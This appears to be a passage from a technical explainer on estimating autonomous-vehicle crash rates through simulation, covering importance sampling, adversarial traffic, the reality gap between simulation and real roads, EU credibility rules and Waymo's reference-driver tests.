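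If engineers know about both regions, they can draw half the scenarios around each crash point and calculate the weights from the combined distribution. This again takes about 450 runs. Arief and colleagues show that such a mixture works when it has a centre for every separate part of the failure region, but engineers have to find all of those parts first.

Another remedy is to keep drawing some scenarios from natural traffic. Yang, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Intelligent Resilience Testing for Decision-Making Agents with Dual-Mode Surrogate Adaptation*, do this for a fixed share of their tests and choose the rest from scenarios that a neural network predicts to be dangerous. They note that this will eventually cover every failure, but in the pedestrian example it would take many runs. If 10% of the runs come from natural traffic, 450 runs have about a 0.14% chance of including a far-side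 crash, and engineers would need roughly 316,000 runs to expect one. However, no weight can exceed 10, and when a far-side crash does turn up, its weight will be thousands of times larger than the others, so engineers can see that their sampling has missed something.

Arief and colleagues propose estimating an upper limit on the failure rate instead of the exact rate. They train a neural network on an initial batch of runs to draw a boundary around every scenario that might fail, then estimate the probability that a scenario falls inside it. A weak network draws the boundary too wide, which makes the limit too high, but this is safer than a limit that is too low. The limit is guaranteed only if making conditions more extreme never turns a crash into a safe run. The faulty filter breaks this rule, since a pedestrian who appears closer than 37.7 m can be safer.

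### Moving towards the failures in stages

Engineers usually don't know where to centre the sampling. The best possible sampling distribution *q* would draw only crashes, each in proportion to its natural probability. Every weight would then equal the failure rate *μ*, and a single run would give the exact answer. But engineers would need to know *μ* to build that distribution, so practical methods approximate it in stages.

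The cross-entropy method fits a simple distribution to the most dangerous runs so far, then samples from it to find more dangerous ones. (Cross-entropy is a measure of the mismatch between the fitted distribution and the ideal one.) For the original pedestrian example with one failure region, it could work like this:

1. Engineers run 1,000 scenarios from natural traffic and keep the 100 in which the car had the least road to spare. In these, it stopped less than 7.1 m short of the pedestrian or hit her.
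2. They move the centre of the sampling to the average of those 100 scenarios, about 1.8 standard deviations towards the crash boundary.
3. They run 1,000 scenarios from the new distribution and again keep the worst 100, this time weighting each by *p*/*q* when they calculate the average. The centre moves to about 3.3.
4. In the next 1,000 runs, about a quarter end in a crash. Fitting the distribution to these crashes moves the centre to about 4.2.
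5. They draw about 450 new scenarios from this distribution and calculate the weighted crash rate.

The whole procedure takes about 3,450 runs, still roughly 900 times fewer than plain simulation. Gietelink, De Schutter and Verhaegen had already updated the sampling after each round in *Adaptive importance sampling for probabilistic validation of advanced driver assistance systems* (2006), but they used a kernel density estimate, which places a small bump of probability around each earlier result. Unlike a single normal distribution, which has only one centre, this estimate can follow several failure regions.

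Subset simulation, a form of multilevel splitting, avoids fitting a distribution. It breaks one rare event into a chain of more common ones. In the pedestrian example, the car has less than 7.1 m to spare in 10% of runs. Among those runs, 10% have less than 4.4 m. The next two thresholds, again passed by 10% each time, are 2.4 m and 0.7 m. Among the runs with less than 0.7 m to spare, 31.7% are crashes. Multiplying these conditional probabilities gives

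0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.317 = 3.17 × 10⁻⁵,

or 3.2 in 100,000. None of the five probabilities is small, so engineers can estimate each one from a modest number of runs.

To get enough runs beyond each threshold, the program starts from runs that have already passed it and changes their values slightly. It rejects any change that takes a run back across the threshold and accepts the others in a way that preserves their natural probabilities. With 1,000 runs at each of the five stages, the relative error would be about 20% if the runs were independent, but many are close copies of one another, so the real error would be larger. Reducing the error to 10% would take at least 19,000 runs.

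Both methods can miss the faulty filter. The first 1,000 scenarios will almost certainly contain no far-side crash, and a pedestrian who appears farther away normally leaves the car more room to stop, so every later stage moves towards the near side. Arief and colleagues warn that both methods can underestimate the failure rate without any sign of it in the results.

### When traffic involves thousands of choices

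The pedestrian example has two uncertain quantities, while a minute of traffic with ten other cars, each choosing an action ten times a second, has 6,000. The weight of the whole run is then a product of 6,000 ratios:

*w* = ∏ *p*(action | situation)/*q*(action | situation).

Even if each of the 6,000 ratios typically differs from 1 by just 5%, the average squared weight is 1.0025⁶⁰⁰⁰, or about 3 million. A few runs with very large weights would then determine the result, and the saving would disappear. *Failure Probability Estimation for Black-Box Autonomous Systems using State-Dependent Importance Sampling Proposals* likewise says that existing importance sampling cannot handle long sequences of decisions in large systems.

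The Michigan group solves this by changing very few of the choices. In its naturalistic and adversarial driving environment, simulated drivers behave as they do in recorded traffic nearly all the time. At each step, the program takes every manoeuvre a nearby vehicle might make and multiplies its natural probability by the chance that it would cause a crash. Liu and colleagues call the sum of these products for each vehicle its criticality. Only the vehicle with the highest criticality may behave more aggressively than usual, and every unchanged choice contributes a ratio of exactly 1.

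Suppose the natural probability that a driver cuts in at a given moment is 1 in 10,000, and the program raises it to 1 in 100. A crash that follows the cut-in gets a weight of 1/100, which is the natural probability divided by the raised one. If the driver doesn't cut in, the weight is 0.9999/0.99, or about 1.01, which barely reduces the run's accuracy.

To calculate criticality, the program has to estimate how the tested car will respond. Liu and colleagues use a model of human driving as a stand-in for the car. If the automated system has a weakness that people don't share, the model may predict no danger, and the program will leave the traffic natural when changing it would expose the weakness. Yang and colleagues call the mismatch between the stand-in and the real system the surrogate-to-real gap, and try to shrink it by updating the stand-in with results from the real system during testing.

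### Dense reinforcement learning

A person or program still has to decide how much to raise the probability of each aggressive move. In *Dense reinforcement learning for safety validation of autonomous vehicles* (*Nature*, 2023), Feng, Sun and colleagues trained a neural network to make this decision. At each dangerous moment, the network picks a probability between 0.1% and 99.9% that the most critical vehicle will make an aggressive move. Large weights make the estimate less precise, so training penalizes the network for each crash according to the crash's weight. The network does best by making aggressive moves common where they are most likely to cause a crash.

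Crashes are so rare that ordinary reinforcement learning made no progress. In most training steps, nothing the surrounding cars could do would affect the chance of a crash, so those steps only added noise. Feng and colleagues' program estimates whether a crash could happen within about a second, deletes the steps where it could not, and joins the remaining ones together. The learning algorithm can then link the outcome of a run directly to the choices that could have caused it. In one crash, a car cut in and forced the tested car to brake, and 2.8 seconds later another car changed lanes and hit it. The method skips the 28 uneventful steps in between.

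They first tried this on a simpler task, in which the network controlled the eight nearest vehicles and received points only for causing a crash. The method discarded 80.5% of the runs entirely and 99.3% of all steps. A network trained on the remaining steps learned to cause crashes, while one trained on all the steps made no progress from the start. The team also proved that removing truly uneventful steps does not change the average direction of learning.

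A version of the missed-region problem also arose in training. A network that learns only from crashes it has caused can reduce its penalties by no longer causing those with large weights. Its score then improves, but its estimate of the crash rate falls below the true rate. Feng and colleagues ran into this problem and fixed it by collecting the training data with a simple, fixed rule, under which the critical vehicle attacked 1% of the time.

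The trained traffic greatly reduced the number of tests needed to estimate the crash rate to within about 30%:

| Setting | Tests in natural traffic | Tests in trained traffic | Approximate speed-up |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simulated two-lane highway, 400 m | 190 million | 91,000 | 2,100 times |
| Simulated three-lane highway, 25 km | 1.7 million | 1,800 | 940 times |
| Simulated roundabout | 8.9 million | 3,760 | 2,370 times |
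| Real car on a highway track | 25 million | 156 | 160,000 times |
| Real car on an urban track | 21 million | 117 | 180,000 times |

On the 400 m highway, the tested car crashed in 0.32% of runs in the trained traffic, compared with 0.000016% in natural traffic. Each crash in the trained traffic therefore counts, on average, as about 1/20,000 of a crash in natural traffic. To check the weighting, Feng and colleagues also ran 234 million tests in natural traffic, and the two estimates agreed. At that crash rate, those tests would contain only about 37 crashes, so the check could not have detected a difference much smaller than 30%, and it is even weaker for individual types of crash.

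The most impressive-looking results, from the test tracks, also need the most qualification. The team drove a Lincoln sedan running Autoware on empty tracks in Michigan and used augmented reality to surround it with simulated cars. The Lincoln received these cars' positions by radio, so the test covered its planning and physical handling but not its sensors' ability to detect objects. The team also replaced its detailed traffic model with a simpler one, because even accelerated testing with the detailed model would have taken around 10,000 laps. The learning method therefore cannot account for all of the extra speed-up, and the crash rates apply to the car in simplified traffic.

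### The Driving Intelligence Test

Several of the same researchers developed this work into the Driving Intelligence Test, which they propose as an independent assessment of a car's crash rate before large-scale deployment. Liu and colleagues published the method and results in two parts in October 2026. The main crash rate had already appeared in their 2025 preprint, so it does not come from a new test of newer software.

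The tested car drives laps of a simulated copy of Mcity, the university's test track, which has six intersections with traffic lights and three roundabouts. The other cars start in different places and behave differently on each lap. A lap ends when the car completes it or crashes. The team ran about 3,500 laps of Autoware over 936 hours and weighted the crashes as described above. The weighted rate was 3.01 crashes per 1,000 miles, or about one every 330 miles, which is about 1,000 times the human rate in Michigan.

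The team bypassed Autoware's perception software and gave Autoware the exact positions of all nearby objects, both in simulation and in a shorter demonstration on the real track. The estimate therefore excludes any crash caused by failing to detect an object. It also applies only to roads with a 30 mph limit, in daytime and in sunny or cloudy weather.

Autoware's high crash rate makes this an easy test of importance sampling. Plain simulation would produce about 100 crashes in 33,000 miles, enough to estimate the crash rate with a 10% relative error. Simulating a car as safe as a human driver would take about 33 million miles to reach the same precision. Importance sampling would be much more useful for that car, but missing a failure region would also matter more.

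The laps also exposed specific faults, which are useful to know about even if the estimated crash rate is wrong. When another car edged into a small roundabout at a particular moment, Autoware replanned its path and then froze. The developers fixed this after the team reported it. On other laps, Autoware took its right of way and drove into cars that were clearly not going to yield. It also stopped in the middle of an intersection for a car facing a red light, because its prediction software did not account for traffic lights.

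The published work also includes a separate test of 14 basic skills, such as responding to a car that cuts in. Autoware passed six, and the 79% collision rate with pedestrians comes from one of the eight it failed. A Tesla running the company's Full Self-Driving software passed all ten cases in a small part of this test on the real track. The testers chose cases to cover different levels of difficulty, without regard to how often each occurs, so neither result is a real-world crash rate.

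### A commercial truck

Most of this research uses simple or open-source driving software, which fails often enough to study. In *Importance Sampling and PCA for Finding Failures in Commercial Autonomous Vehicles*, Warner, Eddy and colleagues (July 2026) tested the planner of a self-driving truck from Torc Robotics, which supported the work and employs three of the researchers. In the simulation, a car merges in front of the truck on a highway while the truck's perception errors shift the car's apparent position. The errors along the road have a standard deviation of 1 m plus 2% of the distance to the car.

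Plain simulation produced no collisions in 2,000 runs. A simple driving model that researchers often use in place of real planners crashed in 40% of runs under plain simulation. The team then tested two ways of choosing the errors, with 300 runs each. Adaptive stress testing, the reinforcement-learning search for likely failures, caused a collision in 94.6% of runs. The other approach resembles the cross-entropy method but fits a diffusion model instead of a normal distribution. It starts with 500 sequences of random errors, keeps the 30% that bring the vehicles closest together, retrains on those and repeats. It caused nine collisions, or about 3%.

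Warner and colleagues classify four of the nine as unavoidable because the truck would have had to brake harder than it could. They attribute the other five to the planner. Both methods found failures that 2,000 ordinary runs had missed, and the team says no one had previously shown either method working on a commercial planner.

However, none of these percentages is a failure rate. Although the paper's title includes "importance sampling", the team did not weight the collisions to recover their natural probability. The 2,000 plain runs give the only rate that follows from the published numbers. With 95% confidence, the truck collides in fewer than about 0.15% of such merges under the assumed errors.

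The weights would make a large difference here. The average log-probability of the errors was −2,870 for collisions from adaptive stress testing and −1,491 for those from the diffusion model. Runs of different lengths are not strictly comparable, but if they were, this gap would make a typical collision from adaptive stress testing about 10⁶⁰⁰ times less likely than one from the diffusion model. Adaptive stress testing may therefore add almost nothing to an estimate of the real risk, despite its higher collision rate.

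Warner and colleagues also assumed a distribution of sensor errors instead of measuring a real sensor's. They treated it as the largest errors that a safety requirement would allow, and argue that a truck with better sensors should be at least as safe. Any failure rate calculated from it would then be an upper limit, provided that real errors behave like the assumed ones. Lasting errors, such as those from glare, may behave differently.

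### How good is the model of natural traffic?

The main objection to all these estimates is that they rely on an accurate *p*, the model of how likely different conditions are in the real world. Stanford AI Lab explains in a post on safety validation that engineers can build this model from expert knowledge or learn it from real-world data. Importance sampling corrects for testing under different probabilities from those in *p*, but it cannot correct errors in *p* itself.

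Rare events are particularly sensitive to such differences. In the pedestrian example, if both standard deviations were 10% larger than engineers believed, the crash probability would more than quadruple, from 3.2 to about 14 in 100,000. If the standard deviations were right but short distances and slow reactions tended to occur together, with a correlation of 0.3, the probability would be about six times the original estimate. If the standard deviation of the delay were 0.2 s instead of 0.1 s, it would be about 44 times the original estimate. In each case, a test based on the old model would still give 3.2 in 100,000 with an error of 10%, because that error covers only random variation in sampling.

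Feng and colleagues fitted their simulated drivers to recordings from two large driving studies in Michigan. They had to replace the standard drivers in SUMO, the traffic simulator they used, because those never crash. They argue that a car's results in the new traffic can represent its real-world safety because the traffic comes entirely from recorded driving. Their comparison with 234 million runs of natural traffic tests the weighting but not this assumption, because both sides use the same traffic model and an error in it would affect both equally.

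For the Driving Intelligence Test, the team also compared simulated crashes with real ones. Recordings of ordinary driving contain too few crashes to learn from, so Liu and colleagues added human error to the simulation. At every step, each simulated driver has a small chance of failing to notice one of the six nearest vehicles for a while. The team adjusted the probabilities of different errors over several rounds until the mix of crash types resembled that in local records. The simulated human drivers then crashed 2.93 times per million miles, compared with 3.00 in Michigan's crash data for 2016–2021.

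This agreement is less convincing than it looks because the team had tuned the errors to crash statistics. A model can also produce the right number of crashes from the wrong mix of errors. If simulated drivers brake late too often and cut in too rarely, the total may still be right, but a car that handles cut-ins badly will look safer than it is. Matching the types of crash reduces this problem but doesn't remove it. The team had no real-world data to compare with the simulated traffic's density, speeds and waiting times at lights, and it acknowledges that realistic human behaviour over long periods is still hard to simulate. A stricter check would be to tune the model on crashes in one city and use it to predict crashes in another.

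The accuracy required of the traffic model depends on the claim. If the model were wrong by a factor of six, Autoware would still be more than 100 times worse than a human driver. But the same error would make it impossible to tell whether a car was 20% safer than human drivers or several times more dangerous.

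## When can a simulated result be trusted?

A failure rate from simulation will be wrong if the simulator gets the outcomes wrong, even if engineers know exactly how often each scenario occurs. The difference between a simulated run and the same run in the real world is called the reality gap. *The Reality Gap in Automated Driving Systems Testing* (Lambertenghi, Weissl and colleagues, 2026) reviews 235 studies of this gap and describes two ways it misleads testers. A false alarm is a simulated failure that would not happen on the road. False confidence arises when a real failure does not show up in simulation because the simulated conditions are easier than the real ones.

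Suppose a pedestrian appears 20 m ahead of a car that is travelling at 13.4 m/s and reacts in 0.5 s. If the simulated road allows braking at 7 m/s², the car stops 0.5 m short of her. If the real road allows only 6.5 m/s², the car needs 20.5 m and hits her. The same error would not matter if she appeared at 30 m, because the car would stop in time either way.

A simulator has to be most accurate near the boundary between passing and failing. Search programs and importance sampling concentrate their tests there, so their results are especially sensitive to the simulator's errors in that region.

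### Where the errors come from

Errors in simulating vehicle dynamics (the car's physical responses to steering, braking and power) tend to hide failures, because simple models leave out worn brakes, soft tyres and delays. Lambertenghi, Flores Valdez and Stocco (2025), in *A Multi-Modality Evaluation of the Reality Gap in Autonomous Driving Systems*, gave identical commands to a small indoor robot car and its simulated copy. In left turns, the simulated car's turning radius was about 1 m, while the real car's was 1.8 m. The simulated car could therefore have swerved around obstacles that the real one would hit. The error was much smaller in right turns, and the team suspects the simulator was tuned on those.

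The simulated car also stopped in 12% less distance, but it was moving about a third more slowly. With equally strong brakes it should have stopped in less than half the distance, so its brakes may have been too weak. The shorter stop is therefore not good evidence of another error that would hide failures. Engineers need to compare stops from the same speed.

Errors in sensor models can mislead in either direction. Simulated data without noise, glare or dirt can hide failures, while a neural network trained on real photographs may misread computer graphics and fail for no real reason. The robot car showed both effects. The team tested a neural network that steered directly from camera images, and a second program that located obstacles with lidar and planned a path around them. On the harder course, one obstacle stood on a bend and another just after it. The table gives the number of failed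 runs:

| Program and course | Real car | Full simulation | Real car with simulated sensor data | Real car with virtual objects added to its sensor data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Camera network, harder course | 0 of 5 | 5 of 5 | 5 of 5 | 0 of 5 |
| Lidar program, harder course | 4 of 8 | 0 of 8 | 2 of 8 | 4 of 8 |
| Camera network, unfamiliar room | 3 of 3 | 0 of 3 | Not tested | 3 of 3 |

Using a real car with simulated sensor data largely removed the errors in vehicle dynamics, but most of the wrong results remained. The lidar program failed twice in that set-up, in different places from its failures in reality, so a matching number of failures would not have been enough to make the simulation trustworthy. When the team gave the lidar program the exact positions of the obstacles, it completed all eight runs both in simulation and in reality, which showed that perception errors had caused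 its real failures.

These results come from a small number of runs with an indoor robot, and chance would produce a split as uneven as 4 of 8 against 0 of 8 about 8% of the time. It is much less likely to produce a split of 5 of 5 against 0 of 5. On an easier course, no run failed in any set-up, so agreement between simulation and reality on easy tests is poor evidence that they will agree on hard ones.

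Simulated road users who always notice the car and give way hide failures, while those who ignore it can cause false alarms.

A simulator that pauses its world while the driving software computes hides failures caused by computing delays. On a real road, a car at 13.4 m/s covers 1.3 m in every 0.1 s of computing. Running the software on a slower computer than the car's can instead cause false alarms. Of the 179 studies in the 2026 review that tried to reduce the reality gap, only two modelled the timing of the computing hardware.

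A simulation can also give different results when engineers repeat it with identical settings. The review treats this variation as separate from the reality gap, although it makes the gap harder to measure. A single run can make a car look safer or less safe than it is. If a car fails in one of every five repetitions, one run will miss the problem 80% of the time. Fixing the random seed lets engineers replay a failure, but each seed shows only one possible outcome, so they need to run many seeds to estimate how often the car fails.

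### Taking simulated failures to a track

In *Formal Scenario-Based Testing of Autonomous Vehicles* (2020), Fremont, Kim and colleagues ran an early test of whether simulated failures happen in reality. They built a digital copy of a Californian test track and simulated a car running a 2019 version of Apollo. The car turned right at an intersection while a pedestrian started to cross, hesitated and walked on. They counted a run as unsafe if the centres of the car and the pedestrian came within 2.5 m of each other. About 2% of the 1,294 simulated runs were unsafe.

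The team then staged seven of the cases on the real track with a dummy on a motorised platform:

| Result in simulation | Cases | Track runs | Unsafe track runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unsafe | 2 | 8 | 5 |
| Safe, but close to unsafe cases | 3 | 10 | 1 |
| Comfortably safe | 2 | 5 | 0 |

Each simulated failure occurred at least once on the track, but three of the eight runs of those two cases stayed safe. One run ended in a collision after Apollo failed to detect the dummy for at least a second. Only one run of the cases that were safe in simulation was unsafe on the track. In that run, the car came within 1.94 m of the dummy, compared with 5.85 m in simulation.

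Some of these differences came from variation between track runs rather than from the simulator. Someone started the dummy by hand when a countdown ended, and in five track runs of the same case the closest distance ranged from 3.4 m to 14.4 m. To allow for this, Fremont and colleagues simulated four of the track runs five more times each, using the conditions measured on the track.

Fremont and colleagues compared the real and simulated trajectories using the Skorokhod distance, which measures the worst mismatch in position or time. It averaged 5 to 11 (in metres or seconds) between the real run and its simulations, but only 1 to 4 among the supposedly identical simulations, so the gap was larger than the random variation between runs. The simulated car turned more sharply than the real one, possibly because the simulator handled a slight uphill slope poorly. They concluded that their simulator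 was not accurate enough to guarantee anything about the real car.

The experiment is good evidence that simulation can find failures worth testing on a track, but much weaker evidence that a simulated pass means the car is safe. The simulated car passed in nearly 1,270 cases. If only 2% of those were actually unsafe, the simulation missed about 25 failures, roughly as many as it found. Five safe track runs of comfortable cases cannot rule that out. Checking many more would take a lot of work, since eight people needed half a day to set up the track and another half-day for about 25 runs.

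### Camera images from neural rendering

Developers hope that learned world models and other neural rendering will narrow the gap by producing more realistic sensor data. *Cam2Sim* (Jannussi, Lambertenghi and colleagues, 2026) tested this with a full-size Volkswagen on a 450 m residential street in Munich. A neural network steered from camera images while a separate controller held the speed at 20 km/h. The team rebuilt the street in the CARLA simulator and gave the network either CARLA's own graphics or images from Gaussian splatting, which fits soft, coloured blobs to photographs of a scene.

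The real car completed all three of its runs. With CARLA's graphics, the simulated car failed all three, leaving the road twice and crashing once before it had covered a quarter of the route. With Gaussian splatting, it completed all three, so the better images eliminated the false failures.

But the simulated car still did not drive like the real one. The real car stayed inside the team's driving corridor throughout, while the simulated car was outside it at 67% of the recorded positions, by about half a metre on average. That distance matters on a street lined with parked vehicles. The real car never failed, so the experiment also could not show whether tests using the rendering would miss failures that occur in the real car. The reconstruction included no moving road users, and the team had fitted the images to recordings of the same street.

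Rendering other vehicles adds another source of error. *RECAST* (2026) describes tests in which changing only how another vehicle was drawn changed the planner's results, so a drawing error could look like a planning failure. Checking only whether perception software still recognises objects can miss such effects. In *Pseudo-Simulation for Autonomous Driving* (2025), a planner trained on real images drove noticeably worse in one set of rendered views than in another, although its perception accuracy changed little.

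*NVIDIA OmniDreams* (2026) describes a similar comparison for a world model. The researchers replace a simulator that reconstructs recorded scenes with one that generates them, and keep the traffic, physics and starting conditions the same. Any difference in the driving then comes from the sensor data. However, two simulators can agree and both be wrong, so engineers still need to compare the results with real runs.

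Most research on the gap between simulation and reality does not measure its effect on safety. Of the 235 studies in the 2026 review by Lambertenghi and colleagues, 107 compared sensor data or perception results, while only 34 measured safety outcomes such as collisions. The review also warns that a reduced gap may still be too large to accept.

### Replayed and reactive traffic

The simplest way to get realistic traffic is to replay a recording. The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2022/1426* (2022) defines open-loop testing as testing in which the virtual environment does not respond to the tested system's actions. In closed-loop testing, simulated objects do respond.

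A fixed recording works well for testing whether perception software detects a pedestrian in low sun, because the software's output cannot change what the camera recorded. The recording becomes misleading when the tested car drives differently from the car that made it.

Suppose the car that made a recording passed a parked van at 13.4 m/s with another car 20 m behind it. When the recording is replayed to test new software, the software slows to 10 m/s in case somebody steps out. The car behind repeats its recorded motion at 13.4 m/s and runs into the tested car after about 6 s. The test reports a collision, although almost any real driver behind would have slowed down, and it would pass software that never slows for parked vans.

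Replayed traffic can also hide failures. If a driver in the recording braked to let the car that was recording merge, that driver will brake at the same moment in every replay, even if the tested car forces its way in dangerously.

Reactive traffic avoids both problems, but its results depend on how realistically the simulated drivers react. Suppose the tested car brakes hard for a plastic bag while another car follows 15 m behind, both at 13.4 m/s. If both can brake equally hard, the follower avoids a collision as long as it travels less than 15 m before braking. It travels 6.7 m if its driver reacts in 0.5 s, but 20.1 m if the driver takes 1.5 s. A simulator with only alert drivers would therefore not show the danger of braking for the bag.

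### The credibility assessment

Regulators do not expect a perfect simulator, but they want manufacturers to show what theirs can be used for. The original text of the EU regulation, which the European Commission has since amended, sets out a credibility assessment for the virtual toolchain, meaning the simulators, models and data behind the tests. Its main requirements are:

- **Management of models.** The manufacturer stores every version that it used to produce approval evidence and can trace each result to the version behind it. It also documents the data it used and the training of its staff.
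- **Scope and limits.** It explains its assumptions, lists the scenarios that it used to validate the toolchain and gives the limits of their parameters. It also has to justify the difference it will accept between simulation and reality.
- **Verification.** It checks that the code solves its equations correctly and that numerical errors are small. If a simulator updated positions only every 0.1 s, for example, a car at 13.4 m/s would jump 1.3 m at a time. The manufacturer also varies the inputs to find out which ones affect the results most.
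- **Validation.** It compares simulated and real results, such as speeds, detection rates and the moment braking begins, and shows that they agree within the stated tolerance.
- **Analysis of error.** It estimates how uncertain the data, the parameters and the model itself are, calculates the combined effect on the results and adds a safety margin where necessary. For models with random elements, it reports how much the results vary and makes sure that it can repeat any run exactly.

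The manufacturer collects all this in a "simulation handbook". The approval authority reviews it and may run physical tests of its own. The regulation does not allow approval based on simulation alone.

UN negotiators have worked on similar rules. By July 2024 they had turned earlier UN guidelines into draft provisions on the credibility of virtual testing, according to GlobalAutoRegs. A proposal of 10 June 2026, also listed by GlobalAutoRegs, would require manufacturers to document the scope of each simulation toolchain and identify its limitations.

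The EU assessment makes it easier for an authority to discover that a manufacturer has used a simulator beyond its tested range. But it sets no numerical tolerance, so a lot depends on the manufacturer's justification. It also requires enough validation scenarios to ensure that the toolchain performs the same way in other scenarios, which no set of tests can guarantee.

Even a toolchain that meets its tolerance may give the wrong crash rate. Zhao and colleagues point out that the field still lacks rigorous methods for translating a simulator's accuracy into measurable safety risk. In a University of York post, Simon Burton argued that developers must validate a simulation before using it to justify less real-world testing, and that some vehicle tests will always be necessary.

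### Ten runs on a dry track

Suppose a developer claims that its simulator predicts stopping distances to within 1 m on dry asphalt, at speeds of 8 to 14 m/s. It sets this tolerance before testing, so that it cannot pick one to fit the results. The validation could go like this:

1. Engineers drive the car towards a pedestrian dummy ten times, at speeds spread across the range. They record the car's speed, the moment the dummy appears, the braking and the stopping point.
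2. They enter the measured conditions into the simulator, because the planned ones may not match what happened, and simulate each run several times.
3. They compare the whole trajectories. A simulated car that reacts too late but brakes too hard can stop in the right place because the two errors cancel out.
4. They compare the stopping distances with the tolerance and check whether the simulated and real cars hit the dummy in the same runs.

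Suppose that in ten test stops the real car needs on average 0.2 m more than the simulated one, the differences have a standard deviation of 0.3 m, and all ten are within the 1 m tolerance. If the differences are normally distributed, there is a 95% chance that the next real stop will be between 0.5 m shorter and 0.9 m longer than the simulated one. Without that assumption, the ten results show with 95% confidence only that at least 74% of such stops would be within the tolerance.

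The simulator is now accurate enough to trust for some braking results. If a pedestrian appears 22 m away and the simulated car stops 2.5 m short of her, the real car would very probably stop in time too. If she appears 20 m away and the simulated car stops only 0.5 m short, the margin is too small to tell whether the real car would stop in time, and engineers should test that case on a track.

The claim also does not extend to higher speeds. If the simulated brakes are 5% too strong, the simulated stopping distance is about 0.6 m too short at 13.4 m/s, which is within the tolerance, but 1.1 m too short at 18 m/s, which exceeds it.

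The ten dry runs provide no evidence about rain. The simulator may have a rain setting that reduces the available deceleration to 5 m/s², so the car needs 18 m to stop from 13.4 m/s. If the real wet road allows only 4 m/s², the car needs 22.4 m, and the simulator underestimates the stopping distance by more than four times the tolerance. Rain also leaves drops on the camera and scatters lidar pulses, neither of which the dry runs tested.

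Ten more runs on a wetted track could support a claim about wet braking, but not about whether the car detects a pedestrian through rain. For that, engineers need sensor data from real rain or a rain chamber. They also need complete runs in the rain to test late detection and weak braking together. Until then, they can use rainy simulations to choose track tests, but not as evidence that the car would pass them.

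## What counts as a pass, and when has enough been tested?

Even with a perfect simulator, engineers need a rule for deciding whether the car has passed a test. They also need a rule for when to stop, because there is always another scenario to run.

### Why "no crash" is not enough

The simplest criterion is that the car must not hit anyone. This is too strict when a pedestrian steps out 10 m ahead of a car travelling at 13.4 m/s, because no car with normal brakes can stop in that distance. The criterion also allows a car to pass by luck. If someone runs out at 2.5 m/s from behind the van 18 m ahead and the car doesn't brake, it misses her by about 0.2 s, so a car that never detected her would pass.

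Li and colleagues call this false acceptance. In their example, two cars approach a merge at the same speed, and they collide only if their distances from the merge point differ by 10 m or less. A car that ignores the other one passes every test in which the distances differ by more than that. Li and colleagues therefore recommend tests that a car can pass only by changing its speed.

Engineers can also measure how close the car came to a crash. One measure is time to collision, which is the time until two road users would collide if both kept their current speed and direction. For a pedestrian 20 m ahead of a car travelling at 13.4 m/s, it is 20/13.4 ≈ 1.5 s. A tester can set a minimum time to collision, so that a near miss counts as a failure.

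Time to collision can miss obvious dangers. If one car follows 5 m behind another and both travel at 25 m/s, the gap isn't closing, so the time to collision is infinite, but the rear car will hit the front one if the front one brakes hard. Other measures catch some of the dangers it misses. One is the deceleration a car needs to avoid a crash. Another is post-encroachment time, the interval between one road user leaving a spot and another reaching it, which is 0.2 s in the example of the running pedestrian. Li and colleagues stress that a poor score on such a measure only suggests risk, whereas a collision is an observed failure. The score also doesn't show whether the car or the pedestrian caused the danger.

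### Comparing the car with a careful driver

As in the adversarial tests, the car can fail for a crash that a reference driver would have avoided, so the standard varies with the difficulty of the scenario.

UN Regulation 157 contains two standards of this kind. *A Diversity Analysis of Safety Metrics Comparing Vehicle Performance* (2023) describes the regulation as a type-approval rule for automated lane-keeping systems on motorways, at speeds below 60 km/h and without lane changes. One requires the system to avoid a collision if the time to collision is above a speed-dependent threshold. *Scenario-based assessment of automated driving systems* (2024) models this requirement as a driver who reacts in 0.35 s and then brakes at 6 m/s². This driver can stop in time if the time to collision is at least 0.35 + *v*/12 seconds, where *v* is the closing speed in m/s. At 10 m/s, that is about 1.2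 s.

The other standard is the "careful and competent human driver", who first lifts a foot off the accelerator and then brakes progressively harder, up to 7.59 m/s². At the published rate of increase, braking takes 0.6 s to reach full strength. From 13.4 m/s, this makes the stopping distance almost 4 m longer than in a model that brakes at full strength immediately. Two reference driver models with the same reaction time and maximum braking can therefore give different answers about whether a crash was avoidable.

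For simplicity, suppose that the reference driver reacts in 0.75 s and then brakes immediately at 7 m/s², as the tested cars do. Starting from 13.4 m/s, the results are:

| Pedestrian appears at | Reference driver (0.75 s) | System that reacts in 0.5 s | System that reacts in 0.9 s |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 m | Hits her at 13.4 m/s | Hits her at 11.5 m/s | Hits her at 13.4 m/s |
| 20 m | Hits her at 6.3 m/s | Stops | Hits her at 8.3 m/s |
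| 24 m | Stops | Stops | Hits her at 3.5 m/s |

At 20 m, the reference driver hits the pedestrian, so the standard does not require a system to avoid the collision. The faster system passes and does better than required. The slower system also passes if testers count only collisions, but it fails if they compare impact speeds or injuries. At 24 m, the slower system fails by either measure.

The main objection to a human standard is that it allows crashes that a machine could prevent. A system that reacts in 0.7 s hits the pedestrian who is 20 m away at about 5.6 m/s. It passes on both collisions and impact speed, although a system that reacts in 0.5 s would not have hit her. If a software update slowed the better system from 0.5 s to 0.7 s, a test based on this reference driver would not detect the loss of safety.

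Testers can answer part of this objection by making the reference driver react faster, using one who anticipates danger, or comparing each release with the previous one. The driver in the Fuzzy Safety Model, for example, brakes gently early on to avoid braking hard later. A human standard still works best as a minimum. A standard based on the best available machine would keep changing, and a new developer could fail it with a car that is much safer than human drivers.

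### Waymo's collision-avoidance tests

*Collision Avoidance Testing of the Waymo Automated Driving System* (Kusano, Beatty and colleagues, 2022) describes how Waymo used a reference driver before it began driverless service in San Francisco and downtown Phoenix. The tests covered conflicts that another road user starts, such as a driver running a red light or a pedestrian jumping from the back of a parked truck.

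Waymo's reference driver is called NIEON, for "non-impaired, eyes on conflict". Waymo's researchers fitted its response times to recordings of real drivers who were watching the road when a conflict began. The model responds faster when the surprising event unfolds faster. It can brake, swerve left or swerve right, and Waymo compares its car with whichever turns out best. This makes NIEON better than any real driver, because real drivers sometimes look away and can't try three manoeuvres and keep the best. In reconstructions of fatal crashes, NIEON prevented 84% of the serious-injury risk for the driver who had to respond.

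The evaluation worked as follows:

1. Engineers listed possible conflicts using crash data, recordings of ordinary driving and the operational design domain (ODD). They built more than 13,000 concrete scenarios, 48% of them with a pedestrian or cyclist.
2. They ran the candidate software through every scenario in simulation. Most of the sensor data came from test tracks.
3. They sorted the scenarios into 35 safety groups by type of conflict and into two broader groups, one for vehicles and one for pedestrians and cyclists.
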